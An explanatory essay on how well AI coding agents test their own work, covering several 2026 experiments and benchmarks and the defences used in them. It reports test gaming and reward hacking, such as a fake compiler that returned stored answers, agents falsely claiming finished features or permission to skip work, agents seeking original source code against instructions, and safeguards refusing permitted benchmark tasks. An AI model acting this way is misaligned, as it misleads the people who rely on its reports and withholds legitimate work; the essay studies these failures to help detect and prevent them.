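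In *agentic testing*, the programmer Dan Luu compared TDD with many alternatives. In every run, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had to implement Zstd, a data compression format, from its published specification. Only the testing instructions changed. Luu tried 26 prompts and four "skills", which are longer instruction files that the agent can open. Some prompts named a technique, such as TDD or fuzzing (feeding a program random input), and others named tools for mathematically proving properties of code. One prompt gave no testing instructions, and another was the joke prompt "make no mistakes". Luu ran each prompt and skill 80 times at each of two effort levels, about 4,800 runs in all, and counted how many passed every hidden test.

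Luu predicted in advance that TDD would do worse than average (55% confidence), that the proof tools would not do better (52%), that "make no mistakes" would not help (95%), and that none of three published skills would help (55 to 65% each). Luu judged all six predictions correct. No condition was far ahead of the rest, and giving no testing instructions worked better than most of the alternatives.

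Judging from the logs, this was probably because the agents mostly wrote the tests they would have written anyway, whatever technique the prompt named, sometimes with a different testing library. With proof tools, they proved simple facts about arithmetic that had little to do with the likely bugs. When Luu asked for fuzzing, they usually sent random bytes. Random bytes are almost never valid compressed data, so the tests kept exercising the code that rejects bad input. Only 10 of the 160 fuzzing runs generated random data with a sensible structure, and half of those found real bugs.

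The TDD prompt produced about twice as many tests, but not better ones. One feature of Zstd splits data into four streams, and the TDD runs were more likely to test it with four identical streams. Luu's revised post, *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, points out that a program that mixes up the order of the streams passes such a test. The library's two-test suite has the same weakness, because the wrong code still gives the right answer for its inputs.

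Luu's own short skill scored highest. It had the agent list likely mistakes before writing any code, then choose test inputs that would give different answers in the right and wrong versions. Even this worked only partly. In one run, the agent identified the order of the bits as a risk, but tested it with data that reads the same in both directions, so the test could not reveal a mistake in the order.

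Luu warns against taking the exact ranking seriously, and one compression format is a narrow basis for advice about software in general. A smaller check on IMAP, a protocol for reading email, gave similar results with 40 runs per condition. In Luu's experience, agents can extend a testing structure with little supervision if a person sets up a sensible one first. The experiment didn't test this, but it fits what Egashira and colleagues' results with reference suites suggest about the value of existing tests.

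Böckeler's *TDD inside the agent loop*, from the consultancy Thoughtworks, is a much smaller evaluation of both design and correctness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote solutions to three small business problems with and without TDD instructions, and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked them without being told which was which. Opus usually ranked the solutions written without TDD higher. It then read the logs and found that Sonnet had planned the whole design before writing code in the runs without TDD, but in the TDD runs had tended to keep whatever structure suited its first test. The TDD runs also used at least three times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, though many were repeats of earlier text, which cost less.

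Böckeler calls the sample very small, and it is effectively smaller because the same two non-TDD programs competed in all three rounds on the medium-sized problem. The mutation scores are more informative than the rankings. Six programs for that problem had 99 or 100% coverage, but their mutation scores ranged from 77% to 90%, with no clear advantage for TDD. One of the TDD programs added a number of employees to a total in dollars, and one of its tests required that result.

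Neither experiment is evidence against tests that a person writes, since the agent can learn from those what the person wants. When the agent writes both the tests and the code, changing the order or writing more tests adds no information. Bhati describes an experiment in which telling agents to write more or fewer tests had no significant effect on whether they solved their tasks.

### When passing the tests becomes the goal

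The gaps described so far are accidental, but an agent's working loop can also push it towards exploiting them. The agent's main feedback is the list of failing tests, and the run ends when that list is empty. A fee function that stored the right answers for the tested cases of 2, 5 and 100 days and returned nonsense for the rest would end the run, just as a correct one would. If the agent can edit the tests, weakening them would also end the run. Making tests pass without doing what they were meant to check is called test gaming.

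Training may make models more likely to game tests, because it often rewards them for passing automatic checks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark by Thaman in which this kind of training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

SpecBench itself measures how far success on visible tests overstates success on the real task. It has 30 tasks, from a small program that reads a data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a specification and a visible test suite that checks features one at a time. A hidden suite then checks the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might group some records and another might join two tables, while a hidden test does both in one query. The specification already requires the combinations, so a program that follows it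 should pass both suites. The measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, had an average gap of 43 to 48 percentage points between visible and hidden results, depending on how the harness searched for improvements. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero. Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse.

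The gap also grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points in tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points in tasks over 25,000 lines. A gap of 100 means that a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. However, length explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

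One reason for the growth is that the number of feature combinations rises faster than the number of features. Ten features make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. The benchmark's design also contributes. The large programs are about nine times as long as the small ones, but the large tasks have an average of 54 visible tests and the small ones 53. That is one visible test per 844 lines in the large tasks and one per 96 in the small ones. Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from sparse testing, and a team with a large project can write more tests.

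Most of the gap was not deliberate gaming, though Zhao and colleagues call all of it reward hacking. When they inspected the programs, they found few intentional exploits and many features that worked alone but failed together. One unfinished database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts didn't share information about the tables, a flaw the visible tests couldn't detect.

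In one exception, Codex submitted a fake compiler that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The harness kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the genuine compiler. A better-behaved model might not have written the fake, but once it existed, a harness that selects on visible tests was bound to keep it.

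### Very long tasks

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 tasks that would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, such as writing a C compiler or a clone of the chat service Slack. It tested 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, for 1,300 runs. Each combination succeeded in less than 30% of its runs. The models date from the first half of 2026, so today's would probably do better, but how these runs failed is still informative.

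GPT-5.5 read the logs of 526 failures and assigned each a main cause. Code that didn't work accounted for 219, running out of time for 165, gaming for 81, stopping too early for 40, and poor self-checking for 21. It also found some sign of weak checking in 524 of the 526, meaning that better tests by the agent could plausibly have exposed the fault before it submitted the work. The 524 figure is less significant than it sounds, because an agent that submits a broken program has, almost by definition, not tested it well enough, and there is no count of how often successful runs had the same weakness. A more modest conclusion is that the agents rarely found the fault that made them fail, even though most tasks came with some visible checks.

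In 13.8% of these long runs, the agent took at least one step towards gaming the checks, and in 10.2% the submitted work contained a clear attempt to bypass them. The rate was 26.0% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, so a team that changes models can change its risk of gaming without touching the codebase. Even when an agent doesn't game the checks, its account of its own progress needs checking. In the Unix study, agents said they had completed features they had barely started, and claimed permission to skip others when nobody had given it.

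### Remedies and the evidence for them

Hidden tests are the best-supported way to detect the problem. They exposed every gap in SpecBench, including the fake compiler. But they protect a project only if someone acts on the results, and each detailed report sent to the agent makes the hidden suite a little more like a visible one. A useful compromise is to tell the agent only that something failed, as Cuadron and Gupta did. This raised the completion rate of their chains without revealing any tests. Desai and colleagues gave agents visible checks on most tasks and kept stricter ones for the final verdict. They argue that without visible checks, the instructions would have to be unrealistically detailed.

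Adding tests to the visible suite is less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy more demands on tightly connected code. On several other tasks, the extra tests made little difference. Extra tests help when the agent can do the work but doesn't know it is necessary.

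Keeping the agent from editing the tests removes the easiest way to game them. The case for this rests mainly on what agents do when they can edit tests, such as the deleted Java tests and the weakened checks that Pasternak and colleagues found. Some of those deletions were surely legitimate, and nobody seems to have run a clean comparison of the same agents with and without the lock. A lock can also block correct changes. The librarian's agent was right to change the expected fine from 60 cents to 0, and if the old test had been locked, the agent could have passed it only by ignoring the request. Before an unsupervised run, the person therefore has to either update the affected tests or set the harness to hold proposed test changes for approval.

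SWE-Marathon combined hidden checks, scans for cheating and restrictions on what agents could access. Together, these defences stopped all 132 bypasses that the researchers identified in submitted work. This record is good but partly circular, because an exploit that left no trace would be missing from the 132. The researchers themselves treat their rates as a minimum.

Mutation testing can show whether a suite is strong enough before anyone relies on it. The harness should run it, because agents seldom do so properly. When Luu's prompt asked for mutation testing, most agents altered a few things by hand and went on writing ordinary tests. Böckeler uses mutation scores to monitor and improve regression tests instead of telling agents to follow TDD. The general approach of generating many tests and letting a program filter them has better evidence. According to Bhati, a system at Meta kept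 a generated test only if it built, passed reliably and increased coverage. About a quarter of the tests got through this filter in one evaluation, and engineers accepted 73% of the system's recommendations in a wider trial. However, because the filter relied on coverage, it could let through a test with a weak oracle. Requiring each new test to kill a surviving mutant would be stricter.

Using a separate agent as a reviewer has had mixed results. The lenient reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's study accepted most wrong implementations, and more than 20 audits failed to reveal that `make` barely worked. Among Luu's runs with a prompt to audit the code, the 42 that used an independent agent did worse than the rest, though agents may have called for help when a run was already going badly. Reviewers may be better at recognising gaming than bugs. Zhao and colleagues cite one benchmark in which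 model judges detected gaming better than hidden tests did, but another in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of cases.

Reviewers who use the program instead of reading its code can also catch what other tests miss. For some of the SWE-Marathon tasks, an agent reviewed the finished application by opening it in a browser and trying to do what a user would do. One Slack clone had passed all its automatic checks on the server, but the reviewer couldn't get past the registration window.

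## Reference implementations as a source of correct answers

Most of these remedies still require somebody to work out the correct output for each input. When an agent is replacing an existing program, the old program can supply those answers. Programmers call it a reference implementation if its behaviour defines what the new code should do. A test suite gives expected outputs for only a fixed list of inputs, so an agent that thinks of a new input has to work out the right output from the specification, unless it has a reference implementation to run on that input.

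A reference implementation also makes the agent's own tests less likely to repeat its misunderstandings, because the agent chooses only the inputs and the expected outputs come from code it didn't write.

### Running two programs on the same input

Suppose the library wants an agent to rewrite its old billing program in a newer language, keeping the original rule of 20 cents a day up to 5 dollars. The agent types 21 instead of 20. A short script can run both versions for every delay up to a year:

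```python
for days in range(366):
    if new_fee(days) != old_fee(days):
        print(days, old_fee(days), new_fee(days))
```

This is differential testing, which means giving two programs the same input and treating any difference in output as a fault to explain. Nobody had to write down the 366 expected fees. The script prints 24 lines, one for each delay from 1 to 24 days. For longer delays, both versions charge the maximum.

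Most programs have far too many possible inputs to try them all, so the script has to sample. If a fault affects a share *q* of the inputs, the chance that *n* random inputs all miss it is

P(miss) = (1 − q)^n

A fault that affects one input in a thousand has about a 5% chance of going undetected in a test of 3,000 random inputs. One that affects one input in a billion will almost certainly go undetected. With the old program, each extra test takes almost no effort, but the program doesn't help anyone choose good inputs. When Luu's agents tested their Zstd decoders with four identical streams, even a perfect reference decoder would not have exposed a mix-up in the order of the streams, because the output is the same in any order.

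Comparing a program's output with that of a reference implementation can flag differences that aren't faults. For example, two correct programs may list the same files in a different order. The comparison also misses bugs that a faithful copy shares with the original, and it doesn't measure speed or memory use.

Deliberate changes are harder to check. Once the new program has a three-day grace period, it differs from the old one for every delay from 1 to 27 days, and the librarian asked for all of those differences. The comparison still works if someone can state how the new rule relates to the old one. Here the new fee for *d* days should equal the old fee for *d* − 3 days, or for 0 days if *d* is less than 3. That check would have caught the fine of minus 40 cents. But the relation comes from the librarian's request, not from the old program. Reference implementations are therefore much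 more useful for rewrites, such as the port of Bun, than for new features.

### Sixteen agents write a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Nicholas Carlini in February 2026, describes the best-known project to use a reference implementation this way. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents had to write it from scratch in Rust, and it had to be able to build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

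The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000 in total. They had no internet access and could use only Rust's standard library. The compiler they wrote was about 100,000 lines long. The model generated 140 million tokens, or about 1,400 per line, so most of its output must have gone into commands, notes, reasoning and code that was later replaced.

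The harness was a simple loop that started a new session whenever an agent finished one. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system made the second choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, sent back its own changes and deleted the text file. No agent coordinated the others, and each usually took what seemed the most obvious next problem.

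Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and their feedback, which involved finding good compiler test suites, writing scripts to build open-source programs, watching for mistakes and designing new tests to catch them. To save space in the context window, the harness printed only a few lines of test output and put the details in a log file. Agents tended to spend hours running tests, so the harness had a quick option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample so that it could notice regressions, but the samples differed between agents. If the samples were independent, 16 agents each running 10% of the tests would cover about 81% of the suite.

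Nobody steered individual agents, but Carlini watched the run and made adjustments, so it wasn't strictly unsupervised. Near the end, for example, new features began to break old ones so often that he added CI with stricter rules. The compiler would have been worse if he had started the same agents and left them alone for two weeks.

The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including a demanding one from GCC, the long-established free C compiler. It built a version of Linux that boots on three processor families. It also compiled the game Doom and large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg.

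### Why the work stalled on the Linux kernel

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, the work was easy to divide because each agent could take a different test. When the pass rate reached 99%, each agent tried to get a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis, to compile.

The kernel could not be divided this way because it is a single program that works or fails as a whole. Even if the new compiler mistranslated twenty of its files, every agent would run into the same fault first. Carlini found that all the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

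Carlini's solution was a new harness that compiled most of the kernel's source files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. This was possible because a compiler translates source files separately and a linker then joins the results. Files from two compilers can work together in one kernel as long as both compilers follow the same conventions for passing data between files. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share correctly. If it didn't, the harness could switch some of the files in that share to GCC and try again.

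Two correct compilers can translate the same file into different instructions, so comparing the two compilers' output directly, as the library's script compares fees, would not have worked. But the whole kernel should behave the same when one compiler replaces the other for a few files.

A little arithmetic shows why GCC had to compile most of the kernel. If the new compiler mistranslates *f* files and handles a random share *s* of all files, then

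P(kernel works) = (1 − s)^f

If there are twenty bad files and each compiler handles half the kernel, about one build in a million would work, and the failed builds would provide very little information. If the new compiler handles only 5% of the files, 36% of builds work and another 38% contain exactly one bad file. Different agents then usually see different bugs, so all 16 can be useful again.

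### Finding one bad file, or two

Suppose a kernel has 1,024 files and the new compiler mistranslates exactly one of them. The harness compiles 512 files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel fails, the bad file is among those 512; otherwise it is among the rest. The next build splits the 512 suspect files in half, and so on. Because 2^10 = 1,024, ten builds are enough to find the bad file. Trying the files one at a time would take about 500 builds on average.

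Halving fails if the fault appears only when the new compiler compiles both of two particular files. For example, it might lay out a shared piece of data differently in each file, causing a fault that disappears if GCC compiles either one. A random split puts the two files in different halves about half the time. The kernel then works when the new compiler compiles either half and GCC compiles the other, but fails when the new compiler compiles everything.

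Carlini did find pairs like this, and needed delta debugging to locate them. Delta debugging is a way of searching for a small set of changes that still causes a failure. In one version of it, when both halves work separately, the search keeps all of one half with the new compiler while it narrows down the other. In this example there are eight files, and the fault needs files 2 and 7:

| Build | Files from the new compiler | Kernel | What follows |
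|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | works | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | works | The fault needs one file from each half |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5 to 8 | fails | One of the pair is 1 or 2 |
| 4 | 1 and 5 to 8 | works | It is 2 |
| 5 | 2, 5, 6 | works | The other is 7 or 8 |
| 6 | 2, 7 | fails | It is 7 |

For 1,024 files, this method needs at most 20 builds to find a single bad pair, while trying the pairs one by one could take up to 523,776. It assumes that a build gives the same result every time, so a kernel that crashes only occasionally could send the search into the wrong half.

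All of this depends on the kernel being split into many files. If it were one huge file, GCC would be just as good a compiler, but the harness would have no individual files to swap.

### What the compiler couldn't do

GCC also did some of the finished compiler's work. An ordinary PC processor starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux limits the code for that stage to 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that step. It doesn't need GCC for this on the other two processor families. The agents had begun to write their own assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program. Both were still buggy, and the demonstration used GCC's.

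The compiler's programs also ran slowly, and were less efficient with every optimisation on than GCC's were with every optimisation off. One agent worked on making the compiled code faster, but the main checks tested whether programs compiled and gave the right results, and slow code can pass those checks.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked. Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. Stronger models have appeared since, so that limit is out of date. The regressions are a more lasting lesson because they happened despite excellent tests, CI and one of the world's best-tested compilers to compare against.

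Two weeks later, Chris Lattner (2026) reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner, a longtime compiler engineer who built Clang, a rival to GCC, considered it a competent textbook design, with the standard stages in the standard order, like something a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. The first major change laid out the basic structure, and the agents kept to it as the program grew.

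Lattner's main criticism was that several design choices seemed aimed at passing tests rather than solving the general problem. Lattner expected the compiler to do badly on code outside its test suite, and thought its list of reported bugs supported this. The large programs it can build are weak evidence against this view, because agents had worked specifically on making some of them compile. GCC could have provided a broader check, since a valid C program with a well-defined result should give the same result with any compiler. The agents could have written thousands of new programs and compared the results, though a reference implementation can only help correct mistakes on inputs that someone tries.

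### MirrorCode

The compiler is only one case, and an expert chose and oversaw it. MirrorCode applies the same idea to 25 programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics. In *MirrorCode*, Rein (2026) announced the first results in April for METR, which funded the benchmark and developed it with Epoch AI.

The agent has to write a new program that behaves exactly like the original. It can run the original with any arguments, but it can't read the original's code or access the internet. According to Epoch AI, it also gets the documentation, a set of example tests, and a tool that scores its program on those tests any number of times. The harness uses compaction to keep long runs going.

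The final score also depends on hidden tests, which make up 34% of all tests on average and catch programs that only store the visible answers. An agent could also cheat by writing a thin wrapper that passes every input to the original program. To prevent this, programs are scored on a separate system without the original. The output must match character for character, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes. Epoch AI told an agent outright to cheat, and with the current set-up no agent managed it.

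The most striking result is on gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that a human engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. Gotree remained unsolved because even the best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, on an unusual case in a rarely used command for dates.

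At launch, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%, The Decoder reported in *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task*. Every model reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none solved any of the largest tasks. The 19-day run in the article's title cost $2,600 and was on one of the largest tasks, so it presumably failed too. Epoch AI estimated that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

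Epoch AI has since dropped the small programs from its leaderboard and raised the budget for most tasks tenfold, to 10 billion tokens, with seven days per attempt, so newer scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Epoch AI still says the benchmark is not fully solved.

The Decoder notes that unsuccessful attempts at launch typically passed at least 90% of the tests. If an unsupervised run returns a rebuilt program that is 90% right and a list of the failing tests, it has saved the user weeks of work. Without the list, the user has a program that seems to work but will go wrong at some point they can't predict.

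### ProgramBench

In May 2026, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark with almost the same design, produced much worse results. It used 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. An agent could again run the original program and read its documentation, but couldn't see its code or use the internet. It could write the new version in any language. Nine models tried each program once, and none of the 1,800 attempts passed every test. The best model passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

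All of the tests are hidden. Yang and colleagues had an agent explore each original program, including its source code, and write tests that took the program's observed behavior as correct. The agent measured coverage and added tests for code it had missed. A separate program flagged weak checks, such as those that only confirmed that a command had finished, and the agent had to revise them. This reduced the average share of tests that a dummy program could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%, and the researchers then removed any that the dummy still passed. The final suites have a median of 770 tests per program. In a sample of 100 programs, they ran an average of 80% of the lines, compared with 57% for the developers' own tests.

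Six days after the paper's date, Lieret (2026) reported the first solved task in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*. GPT-5.5 had solved it at both of its upper effort settings, once in C and once in Python. Scores for some later models need careful interpretation. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests of Claude Fable 5, the model's safeguards intervened on every ProgramBench task. The model either refused or passed the work to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so a score under its name does not measure what Fable 5 can do.

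### Why Opus 4.7 scored 56% on one and zero on the other

Claude Opus 4.7 was the top model on both benchmarks. It solved 56% of MirrorCode's tasks and none of ProgramBench's, although it had a reference implementation to run in both. The size of the programs can't explain this difference. FFmpeg is clearly out of reach, but half of ProgramBench's programs have fewer than 8,635 lines, making them at most slightly over half the size of gotree, and the smallest has 212.

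The scoring is severe because one wrong detail fails the whole task. If each of 770 tests passed independently with a probability of 99%, the chance of passing them all would be 0.04%. At 99.9% per test, it would be 46%. Real tests fail in groups, so the true odds are better, but a small improvement in accuracy can still raise a score from near zero to a respectable level. However, MirrorCode has the same rule and uses hundreds or thousands of tests per program.

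The visible tests are probably the most important difference between MirrorCode and ProgramBench. A MirrorCode agent can see from them which behaviour matters, and after each change it can use the scoring tool to check how much is still wrong. A ProgramBench agent has to think of every input for itself. It could do its own differential testing, and the rules don't limit how often it runs the original program. But GPT-5.4 used a median of only 17 commands per task. The four models that Yang and colleagues examined closely spent between 23% and 34% of their actions on the original, which would mean GPT-5.4 used it about five times before submitting. Opus 4.7 used it more, perhaps 35 times. Both made little use of the original, given that the hidden suites check hundreds of inputs.

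The agents also stopped early. Each attempt could take up to six hours and 1,000 steps, but in 98.1% of cases the agent submitted its work before reaching either limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits didn't hold the models back. They are right about the limits, but every one of those submissions contained at least one error. An agent that sees no failing test has little reason to continue. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on a ProgramBench task, while the near-perfect gotree cost about 66 times as much. Telling an agent to probe the original more thoroughly, or refusing its first few submissions, might have changed the results considerably.

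The remaining explanation is that some of the hidden tests may be unfair. Epoch AI says that every MirrorCode task gives the agent enough information to solve it. ProgramBench argues that the agent can run any command a hidden test runs, so it could in principle discover everything the tests expect, but an agent has no reason to try a command it doesn't know exists. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no tests that used undocumented commands or options. They may have missed some, since the hidden tests for seqtk, a tool for biological sequences, reportedly use two commands that its documentation leaves out. If even a tenth of the programs have a gap like this, no model can score above 90% without luck or prior knowledge. That would still not explain most of the difference between 0% and 56%.

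Opus 4.7 did well when it had both a program to copy and a test suite to find errors in its copy, but it usually submitted something incomplete when it had only the program. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a reference implementation alone makes agents reliable. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference affected the results. The obvious experiment is to give ProgramBench's agents a third of the hidden tests and see whether their results improve.

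### Programs the models may have seen before

Nearly all of these results have the same weakness, which researchers call contamination. The originals are open-source programs, and the models were probably trained on their code. An agent that remembers how `gotree` works doesn't need to infer it from the outputs, so its success is weaker evidence of how it would do on a program it has never seen.

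Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Agents relying mainly on memory should have shown the opposite pattern. Epoch AI therefore thinks memorisation doesn't dominate the results, but can't rule out that it helps.

A screen of this kind can miss a lot if it only searches for matching text. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, point out that two pieces of code can do the same thing while sharing little text. For example, a model might reproduce a program's logic with new names and in a new order.

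In a different check, ProgramBench forced agents to write in a language other than the original's, which Yang and colleagues reasoned should stop a model from reciting the code. Scores dropped noticeably for Opus 4.7 and 4.6, rose by 4.2% for all three GPT models and barely moved for the rest. The Claude models may have done worse because they had been relying on memory, or because they had to use a language less suited to the task. The rule also pushed many agents towards Python, which they may write better.

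Changing the language wouldn't stop a model from reusing logic it remembers. The agents wrote the C compiler in Rust without internet access, and GCC is written mainly in C and C++. But Lattner concluded that Claude had in effect translated large parts of GCC and LLVM, the compiler framework that Clang uses, into Rust. The design documents showed detailed knowledge of both. Lattner doesn't consider this cheating, since he learned from GCC himself while building Clang. But it means the project had a second reference implementation in the model's weights, in addition to the one the harness could run.

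Agents will also look for the original code if they can. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access but told agents not to cheat, a panel of nine AI judges flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks and about 20% of those of Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges often disagreed, so the true rates could be quite different. Blocking internet access removes the easiest route, but Snorkel AI (2026) notes that the ProgramBench team still saw agents trying to game the tasks. On Snorkel's own benchmark, Fable 5 showed signs of detecting that it was in a benchmark in 49% of trials, up from 17% for Opus 4.8, and agents that did so tended to look for an existing solution.

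The ProgramBench instructions printed in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) require an agent that recognises the program to rebuild it only from what it observes. An agent can avoid downloading code, but it's much less clear how a model could set aside what it learned in training, or how anyone would check that it had.

Contamination matters less to someone who wants a new version of a famous open-source tool, because anything the model remembers about it helps. It matters a great deal to a company with a private billing system, where the model has never seen the code, the documentation is probably worse than gotree's, and the running program may be the only complete record of the rules. Epoch AI expects the abilities it measures to carry over to unfamiliar code. That seems likely for the general skill of rebuilding a program from its behaviour, but the 56%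 and 14-hour figures come from publicly available programs.

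## Whether well-structured code makes agents more reliable

Tests and reference implementations catch mistakes after an agent has made them. In the arithmetic for long runs, they raise *c*, the share of breaks that the suite catches. Well-structured code might instead lower *p*, the chance that a change breaks something. Programmers have long believed that it does this for people. The evidence that it helps agents is much thinner than the evidence that tests do, partly because most studies measure how tidy the code is, and tidy code isn't necessarily modular.

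### What makes code modular

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small program into modules. The program takes lines of text, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, and prints all the resulting versions in alphabetical order.

The conventional design has one module for each step (reading the lines, shifting the words, sorting and printing) and a master module that runs the others. Each module is small and has a defined interface, but the interfaces are tables in memory, so every module depends on the layout of those tables. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides a design decision from the others. For example, one module stores the lines, and the others call it to get a particular character of a particular word, so only the storage module depends on how the lines are stored.

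| Decision that changes | Modules to edit, one module per step | Modules to edit, one module per hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | all | 1 |
| Packing characters four to a unit of memory | all | 1 |
| Keeping an index of the shifted lines, not the lines themselves | 3 | 1 |
| Sorting everything in advance | at least 2 | 1 |

Parnas points out that the two designs could compile to identical programs. The designs differ only for whoever reads or changes the code, so a test of the program's behaviour can't measure modularity.

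In this sense, a program is modular to the extent that it keeps each decision that is likely to change inside one module, behind an interface that reveals as little about the decision as possible. Having an interface is therefore not enough if it exposes too much. Suppose the library's fee module offered `daily_rate()` and `maximum_fee()`, and left the reminder letters, the website and the billing code to calculate the fee. The number 20 would appear only once, but adding a grace period would mean editing all three callers. If the module offered `late_fee(days_late)` instead, it would hide the calculation, and only the module would need to change.

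Tidiness is separate from modularity. The version with `daily_rate()` could have perfect names, short functions and small files and still be less modular. `late_fee` could contain two hundred lines of nested conditions with variables called `x2` without making the rest of the program any worse.

Whether code is modular also depends on which changes are later needed. If the library decides that children pay no late fees, `late_fee(days_late)` has the wrong interface. It doesn't receive the borrower's age, so every caller has to change. Parnas advises starting from a list of difficult decisions and decisions likely to change, which requires some ability to predict the future.

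### How boundaries could help an agent

An edit is correct only if it agrees with certain facts elsewhere in the program, such as the name of a function or the unit of an amount. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, count the facts that an agent lacks when it makes an edit:

D = |C \ (R ∪ K)|

C is the set of facts the edit depends on, R is the set of facts in the agent's recent context, and K is the set of facts the model learned in training. A good interface makes C smaller.

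One experiment tested the idea with tasks built around eight values, each stored in its own file and needed to pass four tests. With two values removed, a typical run failed eight tests. With four removed it failed sixteen, and with all eight removed it passed none. The agents often guessed instead of stopping, and a confident guess is the worse outcome when no one is supervising. When all eight values were missing, Claude Code running on Opus reported the problem in all eight runs, while Codex running on GPT-5 never did.

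The number of facts an agent has to find may matter more than the amount it has to read. In these experiments, a fact was as useful 128,000 characters from the edit as right beside it. Clutter seemed to hurt when it was inside files the agent had to edit. Two agents together succeeded in 3 of 12 cluttered runs and 4 of 6 clean ones. Clutter in separate documents did no harm, but these samples are tiny.

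Agents should be more reliable when they have fewer places to edit. If the daily rate appears in nine files and an agent has a 97% chance of finding and correctly updating each copy, it gets all nine right only 76% of the time, compared with 97% for a single copy. One clearly named function is also easier to search for than nine copies that may be written differently, such as `20`, `0.20` and "twenty cents".

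Boundaries could also keep damage local. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes "coupling breaks", in which an agent changes a step that all inputs share, typically by adding an error check, and the program then rejects valid inputs meant for other features. These made up 15 of the 22 breaks with a known cause in multi-agent runs, and 15 of the 27 in single-agent runs. In 14 of the 15 multi-agent cases, the agent had run its own tests after the edit, but none of those tests used an input that the program now rejected.

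That example also shows a risk of modular code. A mistake in the only fee module affects every letter, bill and web page, instead of the one it would affect if each of the nine had its own copy. Developers who share code are betting that one shared mistake is easier to catch than nine possible inconsistencies. This is plausible if the module has good tests, but without them, sharing code could make a bad edit do more damage. Good tests are also easier to write and quicker to run when calculating a fee doesn't require starting the whole billing system.

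### The minimal-pair study

In the best-controlled experiment, *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) kept the agent, the task and the program's behaviour the same and varied the cleanliness of the code. Both work at SonarSource, and they measured cleanliness with the company's SonarQube tool, which counts rule violations such as duplicated logic and overly complicated functions.

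The study used six pairs of repositories, each repository containing between 26,000 and 137,000 lines of code. For three pairs, agents started from a clean private SonarSource codebase and made it worse by duplicating logic, folding helper functions into their callers and adding dead code. For the other three, agents cleaned up a public project. The messier versions had between 3.6 and 53 times as many violations as the cleaner ones. Both versions in a pair had to pass the same tests, adjusted slightly where the internal structure had changed.

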